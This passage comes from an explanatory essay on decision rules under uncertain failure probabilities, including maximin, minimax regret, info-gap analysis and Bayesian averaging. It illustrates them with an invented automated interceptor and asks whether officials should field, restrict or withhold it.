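These figures depend on the uniform distribution over *m*. If all failure probabilities in the interval are equally likely instead, perfect information is worth only 0.6 units. Iskandar recommends calculating the value under every distribution that the evidence allows and reporting the range. If the testers know only the two ends of the interceptor's interval, the range is 0 to 4.2 units. A study that costs 5 units per airfield isn't worth buying under any of these distributions, but whether one that costs 1 unit is worth buying depends on the distribution, which the evidence doesn't determine.

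An official can also value information using the same rule that will decide whether to approve the weapon. Under maximin, perfect information about the interceptor is worth nothing. In the worst case today, restricted use yields 1.3 units. In the worst case after the study, *p* turns out to be 1.35 in 1,000 and restricted use still yields 1.3. The study might reveal a safe weapon worth 9.4, but maximin counts only the worst case. Iskandar advises fixing the rule before seeing the results, which would also stop an official from picking whichever rule approves the weapon.

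### Info-gap analysis

Sometimes the testers have a best estimate but no credible bounds. Info-gap analysis starts from the estimate and asks how wrong it could be before an action no longer meets a stated requirement. Ajenjo, Ardillon and colleagues (2021), in *An Info-gap Framework for Comparing Epistemic Uncertainty Models*, apply it to failure probabilities. Suppose the interceptor's best estimate is a mean margin of 3.5, and the official requires a value of at least *v*. The robustness of an action is the largest error *h* it can tolerate:

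$$\hat h(v)=\max\Big\{h:\ \min_{|m-3.5|\le h}V(m)\ge v\Big\}.$$

| Required value | Error that fielding can tolerate | Error that restricted use can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| 3.3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.02 | Cannot reach 5 |

At the best estimate, fielding is worth 5.3 and restricted use 3.5, but an official who mainly wants to avoid a loss should prefer restricted use, because it can withstand an error in the estimate three times as large. An official who requires a value above 3.3 should prefer fielding. Info-gap analysis also measures opportunity as the smallest error that could lead to a stated windfall. Fielding would be worth 9 if the real margin were 0.39 above the estimate, but restricted use can never be worth that much.

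With this method, nobody has to defend 3 and 4 as hard limits on *m*. But the official still has to choose the required value, and in this example that choice alone determines which action is more robust. The best estimate affects only how large the tolerable errors are. The method also assigns no probability to an error of 0.21, so someone must still judge whether errors that large are plausible.

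The calculated failure probability also depends on how analysts describe what they don't know. In one of Ajenjo and colleagues' test problems, an unknown quantity could differ from its estimate by up to 50%. By their figures, describing it with a plain interval gave an upper failure probability about 11 times the failure probability from a uniform distribution over the same range.

### When caution goes wrong

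Maximin can reject a useful weapon because of one doubtful endpoint. With a simulator discrepancy of up to 0.5, the interceptor's failure probability interval runs from 0.03 to 62 in 10,000. The worst value of restricted use falls to −8.4, so maximin favors withholding the weapon. The decision switches to withholding once the lowest credible mean margin drops below 2.88. An analyst can keep the interceptor out of service by lowering the minimum for *m* from 3 to 2.87, a small change to what may be a guess. Iskandar defends the rule for regulators who need a conclusion that holds under every distribution the evidence allows, but acknowledges that it can be too conservative when the set of distributions is broad.

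With the wider interval, minimax regret still favors restricted use, because its largest possible regret is 8.4 units, compared with 9.9 for withholding. However, the result can depend on options that nobody selects. If a law ruled out full fielding, the largest regret of withholding would fall to 4.0, while restricted use would stay at 8.4. An official following the rule would then withhold the weapon, despite never having intended to field it fully. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) adds that minimax regret often has many solutions when the data can only bound a treatment's effect, so two analysts could both follow the rule correctly and recommend different policies.

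A strict threshold test has a similar drawback. Suppose an official fields the interceptor only if it completes 5,990 live trials without a failure. Manski evaluates such a test by multiplying the chance of a wrong decision by the loss it causes. If *m* is 3, the interceptor almost never passes, and the average loss is about 0.005 units. If *m* is 3.5, the official withholds a good weapon 75% of the time, and the average loss is 4 units. This may be the right balance for a weapon that could shoot down an air ambulance, but the values above already include a loss of 100 units for each wrong attack, so an official who wants still more caution ought to explain why.

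### The Bayesian case against intervals

A Bayesian official would give *m* a probability distribution and choose the action with the highest average value. With a uniform distribution from 3 to 4, the official would choose restricted use, as under maximin. The method is simple and gives one answer, but probability dilution can determine that answer. If the testers raise their maximum for *m* from 4 to 8, the average value of fielding rises from 2.5 to 8.5, while that of restricted use rises only to 3.8. The official would then field the interceptor, and a report that gives only the average value would not show why.

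Bayesians reply that rules for intervals can lead to plainly bad decisions. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes two bets offered one after the other. The first loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But a person who puts the chance of rain between 10% and 80% can't say whether either bet is favourable, and many rules for intervals would let that person refuse both.

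Officials could make the same mistake. Suppose restricted use is not an option and an older fleet runs the interceptor's software. A retrofit for that fleet costs 5 units and prevents losses of 20,000*p*, so it is worth 20,000*p* − 5. Fielding the new interceptor is worth 10 − 20,000*p*, so the two projects together are worth 5 units whatever *p* is. Fielding alone could lose as much as 17 units, and the retrofit alone could lose as much as 4.4. If two offices each apply maximin to their own project, they will reject both and give up a certain gain.

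The remedy is to consider the two projects together. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (Sud, 2013) offers a rule that avoids the problem, but also presents a more elaborate version of the problem that is harder to escape. Economists have also found that maximin choices stay consistent over time when the set of distributions meets a condition called rectangularity, as *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) notes. A weapons office that makes decisions in separate budgets and years may not be able to plan them together, so the objection has some practical force.

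Another problem is that under maximin, free evidence can lower the expected value of a decision, as *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this can't happen when a person has a single probability distribution. Suppose two urns hold ten marbles each, and ten of the 20 marbles are black and the rest white, but nobody knows how the colors are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and a bet wins 3 if a marble drawn from it is black and loses 1 if it is white. The chance of black is exactly one half, so the bet is worth 1 on average.

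If the person learns which urn the coin selected, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1. The bet's expected value then ranges from −1 to 3, so someone who follows maximin refuses it. If they foresee this, they would pay almost 1 unit to avoid learning which urn it is. Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule that allows any undominated option. They prove that this rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes allows them to do so.

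These objections count against applying maximin or any other single rule mechanically, but less strongly against using the interval to rule out bad options. Elga also criticises acting on the interval's midpoint, because it produces exact betting odds from evidence that was supposed to be too vague for them. The same criticism applies to a Hurwicz weight that the official can't justify. A sensible procedure for the interceptor would be to rule out withholding, report that the choice between the other two options depends on whether *p* exceeds 3.3 in 10,000, and require the official to explain that choice. An official who prefers a Bayesian average can still give one, with results for several distributions.

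No decision rule protects against a danger that the interval doesn't account for. Manski observes that decision theory starts from a list of possible states of the world and doesn't deal with states that nobody has thought of.

### Restricted use as a response to a wide interval

An official can treat different airfields differently. Manski shows that when a planner can divide a population between two treatments, minimax regret usually gives some people each treatment, so that neither possible mistake affects everyone. For the interceptor, the share of airfields with restricted use would be

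$$\frac{18.3}{18.3+5.4}\approx 0.77.$$

With 20 airfields, an official minimizes the maximum regret by restricting the interceptor at 16 and allowing full use at four. This split lowers the maximum regret from 5.4 to about 4.3 units per airfield. Maximin would still restrict the interceptor at all 20.

The division can change as evidence arrives. Manski (2007), in *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval*, proposes letting companies sell a new drug to some patients while long-term trials continue, and widening sales if the evidence is favourable. In slides published by the National Academies, he suggests a temporary licence that limits how much of the drug can be sold and for how long.

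Critics of similar schemes for drugs doubt that early approval leads to good evidence. Proto (2017) cites an estimate that about half the drugs that succeed in mid-stage trials fail in the final stage, and reports that the health policy researcher Joel Lexchin questioned how useful patient records would be for checking drugs already on sale. Weapons present the same risk, and an official may find it hard to withdraw the interceptor once units have trained with it and commanders depend on it.

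The form of the restriction also affects what the testers learn. If 20 airfields each have 20 encounters a year, they will log 400 margins. If the real average is 3.5, about 290 margins would be enough to show with 95% confidence that it is above 3.40, assuming the margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The testers could therefore have the evidence in about nine months. But the interceptor would operate only when civilian aircraft were absent, so the testers would learn little about air ambulances from its logs, and the official couldn't safely use those logs to justify normal use.

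A cap on the number of airfields and months, like the cap in the drug licence, avoids this problem because the interceptor would still meet the full range of aircraft, but it also exposes civilian aircraft to the risk. A compromise is to restrict the hours of use and separately test the interceptor, with its ability to attack disabled, against instrumented civilian aircraft. The permission should expire on a fixed date, so that the programme has to present new evidence to keep the weapon in service.

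### Compared with what?

The example gives withholding the interceptor a value of 0, but soldiers with guns would then defend the airfield, and they sometimes shoot at the wrong aircraft. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, argue that engineers should weigh the risk of a new automated system against the risk of existing practice, which is never zero.

Their example is software that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. In a test on 246 images, the software missed two of 64 cracks. They compared three options: a human inspector for every image, the software alone, and a hybrid in which an inspector checks any image where the software reports one of the two more serious defects. The best option depended on the fraction of welds that had no defect. If every defect were a crack, the hybrid would be best overall only when that fraction was above 87.2%.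 They assumed that the inspector never made a mistake, and acknowledged that this assumption was unrealistic and made the comparison as hard as possible for the software.

For the interceptor, the comparison can change the decision. Suppose the existing gun crews wrongly attack protected aircraft in *q* of their encounters, where *q* is between 2 and 20 in 10,000 (also invented figures). If the interceptor replaces the crews, fielding is worth

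$$10-20{,}000\,(p-q),$$

which runs from −13 to 49 units. Restricted use, with the crews on duty for the rest of the time, runs from 1.7 to 7.9. Maximin still chooses restricted use. But minimax regret now chooses fielding, because restricted use could give up 41 units and fielding at most 15. The choice depends on whether the interceptor's failure probability exceeds the crews' by more than 3.3 in 10,000.

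The official therefore needs evidence about the crews as well as the weapon. The evidence about crews may be just as hard to get, since a crew might make only two wrong attacks in ten thousand encounters with protected aircraft. Testing both in the same conditions would help, because haze that causes errors in the camera system may also cause a gunner to make mistakes. If *p* and *q* tend to be high in the same conditions, the range for their difference is narrower than the range calculated from the two intervals separately.

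### Who bears the harm?

Adding up benefits and losses treats one person's gain as compensation for another's loss. The interceptor protects people at the airfield, but the people most at risk from a wrong attack may be passengers in an aircraft passing overhead, who get little of the benefit and probably have no say in the decision. In Manski's division of tasks, researchers describe what could happen and society decides how to value it. A tester therefore has no special authority to set the loss from a wrong attack at 100 units.

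If the official doubled that loss to 200, fielding would be better than restricted use only when *p* was below 1.7 in 10,000. Restricted use could lose 1.4 units in the worst case, so the official would withhold the interceptor under maximin but still restrict it under minimax regret. The testers could report the result for several values of the loss, as they would for *m*, so that the official can see how much the decision depends on that judgement.

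The official could also set a separate limit for people who get no protection from the weapon, such as no more than one expected wrong attack in 20 years at any airfield. At the upper end of the interval, full use would cause about one wrong attack every four years at each airfield. Restricted use would cause one in about 37 years, which meets the limit. Dividing the airfields between full and restricted use would not meet it, because aircraft near the four airfields with full use would face ten times as much risk as those near the other 16.
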